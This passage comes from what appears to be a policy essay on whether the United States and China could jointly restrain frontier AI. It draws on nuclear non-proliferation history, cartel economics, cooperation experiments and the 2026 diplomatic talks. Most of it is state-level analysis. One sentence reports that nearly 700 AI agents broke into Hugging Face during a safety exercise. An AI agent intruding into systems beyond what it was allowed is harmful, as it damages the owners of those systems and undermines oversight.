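| 1975–90 | Two, with milder rivalry | Strong | 2 gained weapons |
| 1991–2014 | One | Very strong | 1 gained weapons, 1 gave them up |

The spread of nuclear weapons slowed from about one new nuclear power every four years to one every eight, and then to one in 24 years. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after 1975.

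These results fit the theory, but three periods and ten countries are not much evidence. The NPT took effect in 1970, only a few years before the NSG began, so it is hard to separate their effects. Some of the countries most able and eager to build a bomb had also built one by then.

Gheorghe doesn't try to explain why countries want nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, twelve countries were seeking the bomb, or had or were seeking the means to build one quickly. By 2014 only Saudi Arabia was still trying. The NSG may have discouraged the others, but some may have lost interest for other reasons. Romania chose a purely civilian program only after its communist government fell in 1989.

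The NSG did not stop smugglers from helping Pakistan and North Korea build nuclear weapons. Pakistan, which was outside the group, then supplied enrichment technology to North Korea and Iran. Gheorghe regards these transfers as a sign of the group's success, since North Korea and Iran had to turn to an outsider. But the transfers also show that a country the group fails to stop can become a supplier itself.

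*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* notes the common judgment that the NPT has limited the spread of nuclear weapons overall but failed against some determined states. By that standard, a regime can succeed despite a few failures over several decades. An agreement to keep dangerous AI from outsiders might have to do much better, especially if one outsider could cause a catastrophe or pass its model to others.

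### Keeping others out without holding back

The superpowers did not show the restraint they demanded of others. Maddux and Macdonald note that the United States and the Soviet Union kept building large nuclear arsenals even after each could destroy the other. The NPT committed them to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament but did not limit how many weapons they could have.

The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to restrain other countries than themselves. Each was safer if fewer countries had the bomb, even if its rival kept all its weapons. But if either had cut its own arsenal, it would have had to worry that the other was secretly keeping more.

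The superpowers also risked less from inspections of other countries than from inspections of their own facilities. In the IAEA's early years, the Soviet Union and its East European allies refused to open their facilities because they thought Western governments might exploit what inspectors learned. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman use this danger to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their own weapons. Under the NPT, the superpowers could have other countries inspected while keeping their own military secrets.

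Buyers also made suppliers easier to monitor. A buyer that wants a better offer has a reason to tell one supplier what another has promised, as Indian officials did with the Americans. A government that secretly builds weapons for itself has no customer who might reveal them.

The United States and China might therefore find it easier to deny advanced chips to other countries than to limit their own AI programs. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since proposed that the two countries cooperate to limit the spread of AI. But cooperation of this kind would not remove either country's incentive to race the other.

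A US–China agreement to restrict frontier AI to themselves might not remove much of the danger. Nuclear weapons do most of their harm if someone uses them, so keeping them to a few countries was beneficial even without disarmament. If merely developing a frontier AI system could cause a catastrophe, the United States and China could still cause one after excluding everyone else.

Other countries might be less willing to accept the agreement if the United States and China kept racing. India objected to IAEA inspections because it saw them as a way for countries with nuclear technology to hold back those without it. Many countries accepted the NPT partly because they got help with nuclear energy in return. The United States and China might similarly have to offer others access to AI.

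### Was it collusion or American power?

The political scientist Francis Gavin, whose work Maddux and Macdonald's collection also reviews, gives the United States most of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues that since 1945 it has used treaties, threats and promises of protection to keep both allies and enemies from getting them. Promises of protection help because an ally that trusts them has less need for its own bomb.

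South Korea's case fits this explanation at least as well as it fits collusion. Its government sought the means to build a bomb when it began to doubt American protection, and gave up after American officials put pressure on it and its suppliers. Gheorghe's account doesn't describe any significant Soviet role.

The period after the Cold War supports the same conclusion. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that countries had been able to evade pressure by exploiting superpower rivalry. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States could pursue nonproliferation more forcefully, and in 1995 the NPT's members extended it indefinitely. Gheorghe likewise finds that control of nuclear sales was strongest when there was only one superpower.

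American power doesn't explain everything, however. The Soviet Union also pressed France and West Germany to join the NSG, and it could have supplied countries that the United States refused. American pressure weakened when it got in the way of competing with Moscow. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear program "for the time being".

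Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst whom Gheorghe quotes, says that the superpowers worked together in the NSG without interruption. This supports the idea of collusion, but it raises a doubt about Gheorghe's theory, because the cooperation continued even as superpower rivalry intensified again in the early 1980s. An established group may survive a level of rivalry that would have prevented it from forming.

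Most likely, American power did more to stop particular countries, while Soviet cooperation limited which other suppliers they could turn to. If so, the nuclear record is less encouraging for a US–China agreement than it would be if collusion between the superpowers had been the main restraint. The United States had few serious rivals during the NSG's strongest years, whereas China is both its main competitor in AI and a possible supplier to countries the United States wants to exclude.

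It isn't clear that the United States and China can still cooperate even on nuclear weapons. Macdonald asks whether China will want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that an arms race among the United States, China and Russia could lead to unchecked proliferation. In her later book *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe expects rivalry among several great powers to let buyers play suppliers off against each other again. But there has been no period of such rivalry since 1945 to test her prediction against.

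An agreement to deny AI chips to other countries would depend on both members being willing to refuse sales. The United States could press its allies to stop supplying a country, but this would achieve little if China sold that country good enough chips. The Soviet Union similarly had little success in restricting Romania's nuclear program while Canada was eager to sell Romania reactors.

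## Whether two members cooperate better than many: experiments and cartel records

The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not start until France and West Germany agreed, and it later needed every member's consent to exempt India. A US–China agreement would need the consent of only two members. Economists generally expect small cartels to be easier to maintain than large ones. Laboratory experiments partly support this, but the records of real cartels are harder to interpret.

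### Why each new member adds temptation

In the basic model, two identical firms that compete on price can sustain collusion if δ is at least 0.5. If n firms share the profit equally, then C = 1/n, T = 1 and R = 0 as fractions of the total, and the incentive constraint becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Levenstein and Suslow explain that a cheating member can take the cartel's total profit whatever the cartel's size, but each member's share from cooperating shrinks as the cartel grows. Cheating therefore gains a member of a two-firm cartel an extra half of the total profit, and a member of a ten-firm cartel an extra nine-tenths.

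Numbers matter less if firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. A cheater then can't take the whole market, because its extra output lowers the price of everything it sells. The table compares the two cases, assuming for the second that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and that every firm has the same constant cost per unit:

| Members | Lowest δ if firms choose prices | Lowest δ if firms choose output |
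|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Restraint on AI may not follow either pattern. Firms in a cartel have to divide the profit, but if an AI agreement makes a catastrophe less likely, each member gets the full benefit however many others there are. C might therefore stay about the same as more members join. T might still rise, because a successful cheater would get ahead of more rivals.

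A small agreement has other advantages. If one of two members breaks it, the other knows who is responsible, whereas a member of a five-country agreement has four suspects. The chance that at least one member is too impatient to comply also grows with the number of members. If each country independently has a 90 percent chance of being patient enough, there is an 81 percent chance that two countries both are, but only a 59 percent chance that all five are.

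### Laboratory markets with two to five firms

In a typical laboratory market, each participant runs a firm and repeatedly chooses how much it produces. The price falls as total output rises, so the participants earn the most as a group if they all limit production. Economists compare their output with the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game and treat lower output as a sign of possible collusion.

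Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, used markets of this kind with two to five firms. According to a later paper, *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, output was more collusive with two firms than with four, and more of the two-firm markets qualified as collusive. Roux and Thöni replicated the result in 2015. Fonseca and colleagues found in 2018 that output also became more collusive when the number of firms fell from six to four. The difference between two and three firms is less certain. Waichman and colleagues found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the effect was not statistically significant when the participants were managers.

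Larger groups may not become collusive even when given more time. An earlier experiment had found that markets that looked very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds slowly became collusive over the course of 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated it and got the same result with two firms. With four, no market became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the Nash equilibrium throughout.

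The difference between two and four firms seems too large for the incentive constraint to explain, since the threshold rises only from 0.53 to 0.61. Participants' uncertainty about what the others would do may explain it better. If each rival has an 80 percent chance of holding back, a firm with one rival can be 80 percent confident that nobody will cheat, but a firm with three rivals can be only 51 percent confident. Fonseca and Waichman's findings come from markets in which firms could not communicate. Governments can, and negotiation might give a larger group of countries some of the confidence that these firms lacked, so the experiments probably overstate the advantage of having only two members.

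### Why two players often fail to cooperate

Two players don't always cooperate, even when both would gain. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers on 2,415 people playing the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the pair would play another. The chance of another round serves as the discount factor, because a player who expects the game to end soon has less to lose by cheating. When a game ended, the players started another, usually with different partners.

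The survey's estimates of how many players cooperate in the first round, for one set of payoffs, show how much experience matters:

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In their first game, players responded only slightly to how likely another round was. Their behaviour was much closer to the theory's predictions after several games, and they were more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had. The United States and China could study earlier arms agreements, but they couldn't practise this one 14 times before it took effect.

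Meeting the incentive constraint also did not guarantee cooperation. In the seventh game, 49 percent of players began by cooperating when the constraint held, compared with 14 percent when it did not. Players cooperated less when they stood to lose more by complying while their partner cheated. The constraint leaves out this loss because it assumes each member expects the other to comply.

We can add the missing doubt to the basic model. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its rival will comply until someone cheats, and that otherwise the rival will race from the start. Complying until the rival races is worth

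pC / (1 − δ) + (1 − p)[S + δR / (1 − δ)]

and racing from the start is worth

p[T + δR / (1 − δ)] + (1 − p)R / (1 − δ)

With the earlier illustrative payoffs (C = 3, T = 5, R = 1, S = 0) and δ = 0.8, the government does better by complying if p is at least 14 percent. If S, the payoff from complying alone, is −8 instead, p must be at least 60 percent, although the incentive constraint has not changed. In one experiment where a player who complied alone lost eight times as much as a pair gained by cooperating, very few people cooperated, even though the constraint held. If falling behind in AI would be disastrous, a government might refuse to sign an agreement that both countries would otherwise have good reason to keep.

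The experiments support the basic model's account of why people cooperate. Personality and altruism had no consistent effect when the constraint held, and players were more likely to cheat if they knew they were in the last round. Most players always cheated, punished cheating permanently, or copied their partner's previous move.

### Cooperation when players can't see clearly

People can also cooperate when their information about their partner is usually right but sometimes wrong. In an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, each player had a 10 percent chance of receiving a false report of what the other had done. In the later games, 61 percent of players began by cooperating, compared with 65 percent of those who always received correct reports. The figure was 73 percent when each player could also see the other's report.

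When Matsushima and Toyama varied the accuracy of the reports, about 78 percent of players began by cooperating at 90 percent accuracy, but only 44 percent did at 60 percent. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that about 43 percent would cooperate in a one-round game, so very unreliable monitoring may be no better than none.

Players also became more forgiving when information was poor. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, each move usually had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed by accident. Strategies that overlooked an apparent breach, or returned to cooperation after punishing one, accounted for 74 percent of play, up from 47 percent without accidents. Some players waited for two or three apparent breaches in a row before they retaliated.

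Waiting for a second signal before responding can prevent many mistakes. If each check has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of two false alarms in a row is only 1 percent. But waiting also gives a real cheater more time. A student in a laboratory experiment loses a little money by waiting, whereas a government might give its rival enough time to complete a secret advance.

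### How long real cartels last

Average cartel duration ranges from 3.7 to 10 years across the studies that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed in 2006. The ten-year average comes from Japanese export cartels, which had active support from their government. Many cartels collapse within a year, but others last for decades. The DeBeers diamond cartel operated for a hundred years before its first breakdown.

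In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had successfully prosecuted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a standard deviation of 5.8. Antitrust action ended almost 80 percent of them. About one-sixth broke up earlier because of cheating or growing competition from outsiders. Cheating was the main cause in six of these cases, which leaves roughly seven that broke up mainly because of outside competition. Cheating also occurred in many of the cartels that survived.

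Even a prosecution can have an economic cause, because members may confess when a cartel stops being worth protecting. The French company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to one cartel in methionine and another in methylglucamine. Monsanto, a large and growing methionine producer, had refused to join the methionine cartel, and by the end that cartel had little effect on prices. The methylglucamine cartel had only two members, who controlled the entire world market. When Rhône-Poulenc was in trouble over a third cartel, in vitamins, it told the authorities about the methionine cartel but not the methylglucamine one.

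The methylglucamine cartel is an encouraging example for a two-member agreement, but its success probably depended at least as much on the absence of outsiders as on its size. In vitamin B6, by contrast, Chinese producers outside the cartel increased their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned it the following year.

The 81 cartels had 7.4 members on average, and the largest had 35. This doesn't show that large groups collude as well as small ones, because many of the large cartels relied on a trade association to organize them. Two firms may also be able to keep prices high without ever meeting, which would leave prosecutors no agreement to discover.

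### What prosecutors miss

Samples of prosecuted cartels overrepresent long-lived ones, because a cartel that collapses after a few months has little time to attract attention. Suppose that half of all cartels would last one year if left alone and half would last ten, and that authorities have a 10 percent chance of catching any cartel in each year it operates. They would catch 10 percent of the short-lived cartels and 65 percent of the long-lived ones. Long-lived cartels would therefore make up about 87 percent of the cartels in their records.

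Cartel records can also understate how long cartels last, because prosecution ends some that might have continued for years and the most careful conspirators may never be caught. Case studies have a different bias, because researchers often choose cartels with long or eventful histories. Across the 19 industries that Levenstein and Suslow examined through case studies, the average cartel duration was 14 years, but the median was only 6.

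Neither the 2006 survey nor the later study includes cartels run by states, partly because governments also pursue political influence and economic stability. We therefore can't use their figures to estimate how many years a US–China agreement would last. But the figures show that agreements can last a long time without a court to enforce them, even when members sometimes cheat.

### Doing without a third member

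With only two members, there is also no third party to mediate or help punish a cheater. Camera and Casari tested the value of such help in groups of four people who changed partners between rounds and could see how everyone had behaved. In the second round, players cooperated 62 percent of the time with a new partner who had cheated someone else in the first, compared with 89 percent if the partner had cooperated. They cooperated only 40 percent of the time with a partner who had just cheated them. Two countries would lose punishment by bystanders but keep punishment by the victim, which was the stronger response in the experiment.

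An outside organization could do some of a third member's work. Many cartels send their sales figures to an independent auditor or a trade association. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with trade associations were less likely to collapse on their own. The same was true of the third of cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales differed from their allotted amounts. These arrangements may not fully explain the difference, since firms that already trust each other probably find them easier to set up. The United States and China could hire inspectors and agree on compensation, although either could refuse to pay it, just as it could refuse to pay a fine.

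### When the two members are unequal

Two unequal members can find it harder to cooperate than three equal ones. If firms compete on price and a member receives a share s of the cartel's profit, its incentive constraint is

δ ≥ 1 − s

In a two-firm cartel that divides its profit 70–30, the smaller member needs a discount factor of at least 0.70 to keep to the agreement, compared with 0.67 for each member of an equal three-firm cartel. The smaller member may be less tempted to cheat than these figures imply if it can't produce enough to take over the whole market.

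Economists disagree about whether a dominant member helps a cartel last. It can hold the group together by cutting its own output when demand is weak, or by threatening to flood the market. But it can be hard to discipline if its partner is too small to hurt it. Firms with different costs may have no obvious price to settle on, and they may have to bargain again whenever conditions change. The United States and China would face this problem if one gained an advantage in chips or algorithms after they agreed on a limit.

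A member in serious decline is especially dangerous to a cartel. Levenstein and Suslow found that firms close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding. In a model by Fershtman and Pakes, a stronger firm may also prefer to drive a failing partner out of business. A government that expected its rival to fall permanently behind might similarly prefer winning the AI race to preserving the agreement.

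### Companies inside each country

An agreement between two governments would also have to restrain the companies under them. An American or Chinese AI company could gain on its domestic rivals by secretly passing the limit, even if no foreign company did the same. Suppose each country had five laboratories capable of doing this, and each laboratory had a 2 percent chance per year of doing it without its government's approval. The chance of at least one breach in any given year would be about 18 percent, even if both governments kept to the agreement.

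The other government might not be able to tell a disobedient company from a secret state program. If it excused every breach that its rival blamed on a company, the rival could cheat through companies and deny responsibility. If it retaliated every time, the two countries could end up racing because of a breach that neither government had wanted. As in the railway cartel, deterring cheating may require sometimes punishing members that did not cheat.

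Unlike a cartel, a government can use courts and police against the companies it wants to restrain. The threat of a race then only has to deter two governments, provided both are able and willing to enforce the limit at home. The agreement could encourage enforcement by imposing a smaller penalty for a breach that a government found and reported itself. Successful cartels often leave routine monitoring and disputes to lower-level managers, while executives set policy. A similar arrangement might let officials deal with a company's breach before it became a crisis between the two leaders.

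Companies also employ people who might reveal a secret advance. Whistleblowers prompted investigations of several cartels in the 2011 study, including those in lysine and citric acid. A government that hid forbidden work inside a company would have to keep the company's engineers and managers quiet. But a leak would help only if the other government believed it soon enough to respond.

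## What has been proposed and agreed between the United States and China

Members of a cartel have to decide what each of them gives up, whom they keep out, who inspects and who punishes. Researchers have proposed very different terms for an AI agreement on these points, but the American and Chinese governments have not settled any of them. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and in November President Trump promised "joint guardrails" without describing them.

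### A halt to frontier AI

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Its researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence until someone could build it safely, which might take decades. People could still use existing AI.

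The coalition would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval, and it would monitor them. Developers could do smaller runs freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so both countries would have to keep new training runs well below the size of runs their companies have already done.

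Because better algorithms could get around this limit, the coalition would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would enforce these restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This is probably the hardest part of the agreement to police, since research ideas are easier to hide than data centers.

The coalition would police training by finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones and checking what the chips were computing. It would not let anyone keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

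By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, assuming each ran at half its maximum speed of about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. But a hidden site with 1,000 chips, costing about $31 million at the same price, would pass the upper limit in 12 days. Inspectors could easily miss a run that short, so they would have to find the chips beforehand. A much larger breach would be harder to hide, because the same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, and a country in a hurry would need a bigger site.

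Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later reduce the need for visits. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips through methods such as tracing supply chains and monitoring electricity use. The United States and China would each verify the other's compliance independently, so neither would have to trust a shared inspectorate. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, the danger that Coe and Vaynman emphasize.

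An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Other powerful states could join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Both countries would face the same limit on each training run, which avoids the arguments over baselines that OPEC+ members have. The sacrifice would still be unequal because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the United States would give up its lead.

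### Everyone else in the halt

Scher and colleagues want to stop every country, including the United States and China, from developing frontier AI, and they want nearly every country to join the agreement. They reject a two-country agreement without global enforcement because they expect the next closest developer to reach the frontier within a couple of years.

Countries that joined could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and export controls on AI chips and the inputs needed to make them. If these measures failed, the coalition would disrupt those countries' attempts to build superintelligence.

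These measures would work much better against a third country than against either leader. If either leader cheated, sanctions from smaller members would matter less than the other leader's response. The agreement would still depend on each leader's willingness to punish the other, as in the basic model.

Scher and colleagues think their terms would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but that advances in AI could undermine them. They also recognize that governments lack the political will to adopt the terms, and suggest building up to the full agreement in stages. They are optimistic that other countries would join if both leaders became very worried about superintelligence. As in the basic model, that worry would also reduce the policing needed. A government that thought the danger remote would have little reason to give up decades of progress.

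Plan A (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposes a different timetable, with an agreement in 2029 and a pause from 2035 to 2040. That would leave six years to build up inspections before the pause. Scher and colleagues think waiting is dangerous because chips may spread to more places and AI may begin to speed up its own development, which would both make a halt harder to verify. A five-year pause is a smaller sacrifice than one lasting several decades, but if both governments knew when it would end, they would face the last-round problem from the basic model.

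### A cartel to mark military AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The agreement would not stop AI development. Their chapter, *Competition and Collusion*, appeared in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

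Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because of how it differs from nuclear technology. Nuclear programs need facilities that outsiders can observe, and the technology has a fairly narrow set of uses. AI is used throughout the civilian economy and the armed forces, and the same system can often serve either. For example, a model that plans delivery routes for a retailer might also plan supply convoys for an army. To find out which it was doing, an inspector might have to examine both commercial and military secrets.

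They would therefore change what inspectors have to look for. Cartel members would agree on standards that distinguish military systems, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Rivals could support this without trusting each other, because they share an interest in being able to tell what each other's AI is for.

The two governments could not do this alone, since companies in several countries make AI that an army could use. If a large supplier ignored the standards, its products would blur the line for everyone. Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies would have commercial reasons to join:

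- Governments might pay more for systems that meet the standards.
- Companies that did not meet them could lose access to lucrative markets.
- States could provide resources to help companies comply.

These incentives reverse the outsider's advantage in the oil example, because a company outside the AI cartel would lose customers. The threat of losing customers would be weaker for a company that sold mainly to governments outside the cartel.

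Members should also have less reason to cheat than under a halt, because they would not have to give up any capability. Suppose that C is still 3 and R is still 1, but that a member gains only 0.5 by disguising a military system as a civilian one, so that T is 3.5. The incentive constraint becomes

δ ≥ (3.5 − 3) / (3.5 − 1) = 0.2

compared with 0.5 in the original example. With δ = 0.8, the agreement could survive cheating that went unseen for up to seven periods instead of three.

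But cheating might go undetected for much longer than that. A watermark can show that a system is military, but a cheater could leave it off. Separate hardware might work better, because inspectors could check which chips a weapon carries without reading its software. The cartel would also be least reliable for the systems that benefit most from disguise, such as those designed for a surprise attack.

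How much danger the cartel would remove depends on the danger's source. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, blames uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and intentions. If she is right, clearer signs of what each system is for could prevent much conflict. Miles Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. A standard for marking military AI would not slow the race, but the same cartel might enforce the baseline safety standards Brundage also calls for.

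### The dialogue and the incident channel

After Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). They held the first one shortly before President Xi visited Washington in late September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

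The White House announced the visit's results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Its purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The two countries would meet again by November and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

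China published almost the same terms the next day. The seventh of eight points in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) covers a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The main difference is that the Chinese text uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. Neither government announced a limit on the AI it could build.

They also did not explain how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying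 each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports.

Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. This had already happened to private companies. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise. If such agents attacked a Chinese hospital, a prompt call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident.

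The channel could help a future agreement in the same way, by reducing false alarms. In the railway section, a trigger with a 10 percent false-alarm rate left the two countries racing a third of the time. If honest explanations halved that rate, four periods of punishment would be enough instead of five, and the countries would race about 17 percent of the time.

But a cheater could also call and claim that a secret training run was an accident. If such excuses also halved the chance of catching a cheater, no punishment would be long enough to deter cheating. The channel would therefore need inspectors who could check explanations, because otherwise each government would learn only what the other chose to report.

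### Bessent's remarks and the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the September summit, described somewhat broader plans on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

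If American and Chinese experts ran the same tests and found the same dangerous behavior, each government would have better evidence that the other's fears were real. In a coordination game, that might be enough to make both hold back. But testing models before release would not reveal one that a government kept for its own use.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always remained under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on the official Chinese news agency. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

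This understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work in practice.

Both leaders probably want to keep control of their armed forces, so they may have little temptation to break such a rule in peacetime, but war could change this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make. Even with clear definitions, an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation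 or merely approved it.

The understanding is closer to Vaynman and Volpe's cartel than to a halt, because it concerns the military use of AI and leaves both countries free to improve the technology. But the two governments have not agreed on the marks or separate hardware that would help each check the other's conduct.

Also on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. He had previously argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The two leaders may say more when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

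### The missing parts of a restraint club

By late November 2026, the arrangement between the two governments had little in common with either the proposed halt or the proposed cartel:

| | Scher and colleagues | Vaynman and Volpe | The two governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members give up | Large training runs and some AI research | Freedom to disguise military AI as civilian | No AI development; major military action without a human, by an unwritten understanding |
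| Whom members keep out | Countries that refuse to sign, by denying them AI chips | Companies that ignore the standards, by denying them customers | No third country |
| Who inspects | The coalition, with separate checks by the US and China | Members of the cartel | Nobody |
| Who punishes | The coalition, with sanctions or by disrupting AI projects | Members, through lost sales | Nobody |

The two countries could punish breaches of an AI agreement without creating new institutions, because either could threaten to end their trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But that threat can't deter a breach until both sides know what counts as one, and they have not agreed on any limits.

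Both governments want to reduce accidents, but neither has offered to slow down. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said whoever won in AI would win overall, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article, the Chinese economist Cui Fan concluded that the United States seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

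China has little reason to accept a limit that would make the US advantage permanent. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the September results might already be close to the most the current relationship allowed.

The two governments also disagree about what role other countries should have. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the talks must not "drift toward global governance". On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed talks with Washington but said that the United Nations should be central to governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China has been courting other countries with open-source AI, which they can download and run themselves. A member of a restraint club would have to stop sharing its most capable models this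 way.

Existing US restrictions on access to AI mainly target China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department introduced rules to stop Chinese users from renting advanced chips in overseas data centers. China objected. According to Bessent, the best chip that Chinese companies could buy under license was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier.

Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. Such a ban could make it harder for third countries to get computing power, although he presented it as a way to keep investment at home. It would be an American policy rather than a joint one, and other countries could still build their own data centers if they could buy the chips.

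Years of US efforts to keep advanced chips from China could make it harder for the two countries to jointly exclude others later. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, although he thought they were probably many years behind. If Chinese companies succeed, the United States will need China's help to keep advanced chips from other countries.

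## Whether either member would cheat: models of a secret AI advance

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI, so researchers have used models to study what would happen if one country secretly advanced while the other held back. Gan's model is the most detailed, but it comes from a single working paper and uses assumed payoffs, so it can show how an agreement might fail but can't predict when.

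### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan supposes that one country is six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's ideas, published work or models. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, κ, of the remaining gap, G. The follower's monthly progress is therefore

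a + κG

If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the gap t months later is

G = (G₀ + a/κ)e^(−κt) − a/κ

Setting G to zero gives the catch-up time:

τ = ln(1 + u) / κ, where u = κG₀ / a

The ratio u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose that u is 3.9 and κ is 0.133. The follower at first covers a sixth of the original gap each month, which is how fast the leader was moving before it stopped. The follower slows down as the gap narrows, because it has less to learn from the leader. It closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By the end, it is covering only about 3 percent of the original gap each month.

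The twelve-month figure is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project's judgments, then calculated that together they imply diffusion accounts for about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in six months.

The six-month lead is realistic. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The follower's reliance on diffusion is more doubtful. In Gan's full calibration, the follower's own research achieves only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would, which seems too low for a country whose companies train their own large models.

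### How much monitoring would deter cheating

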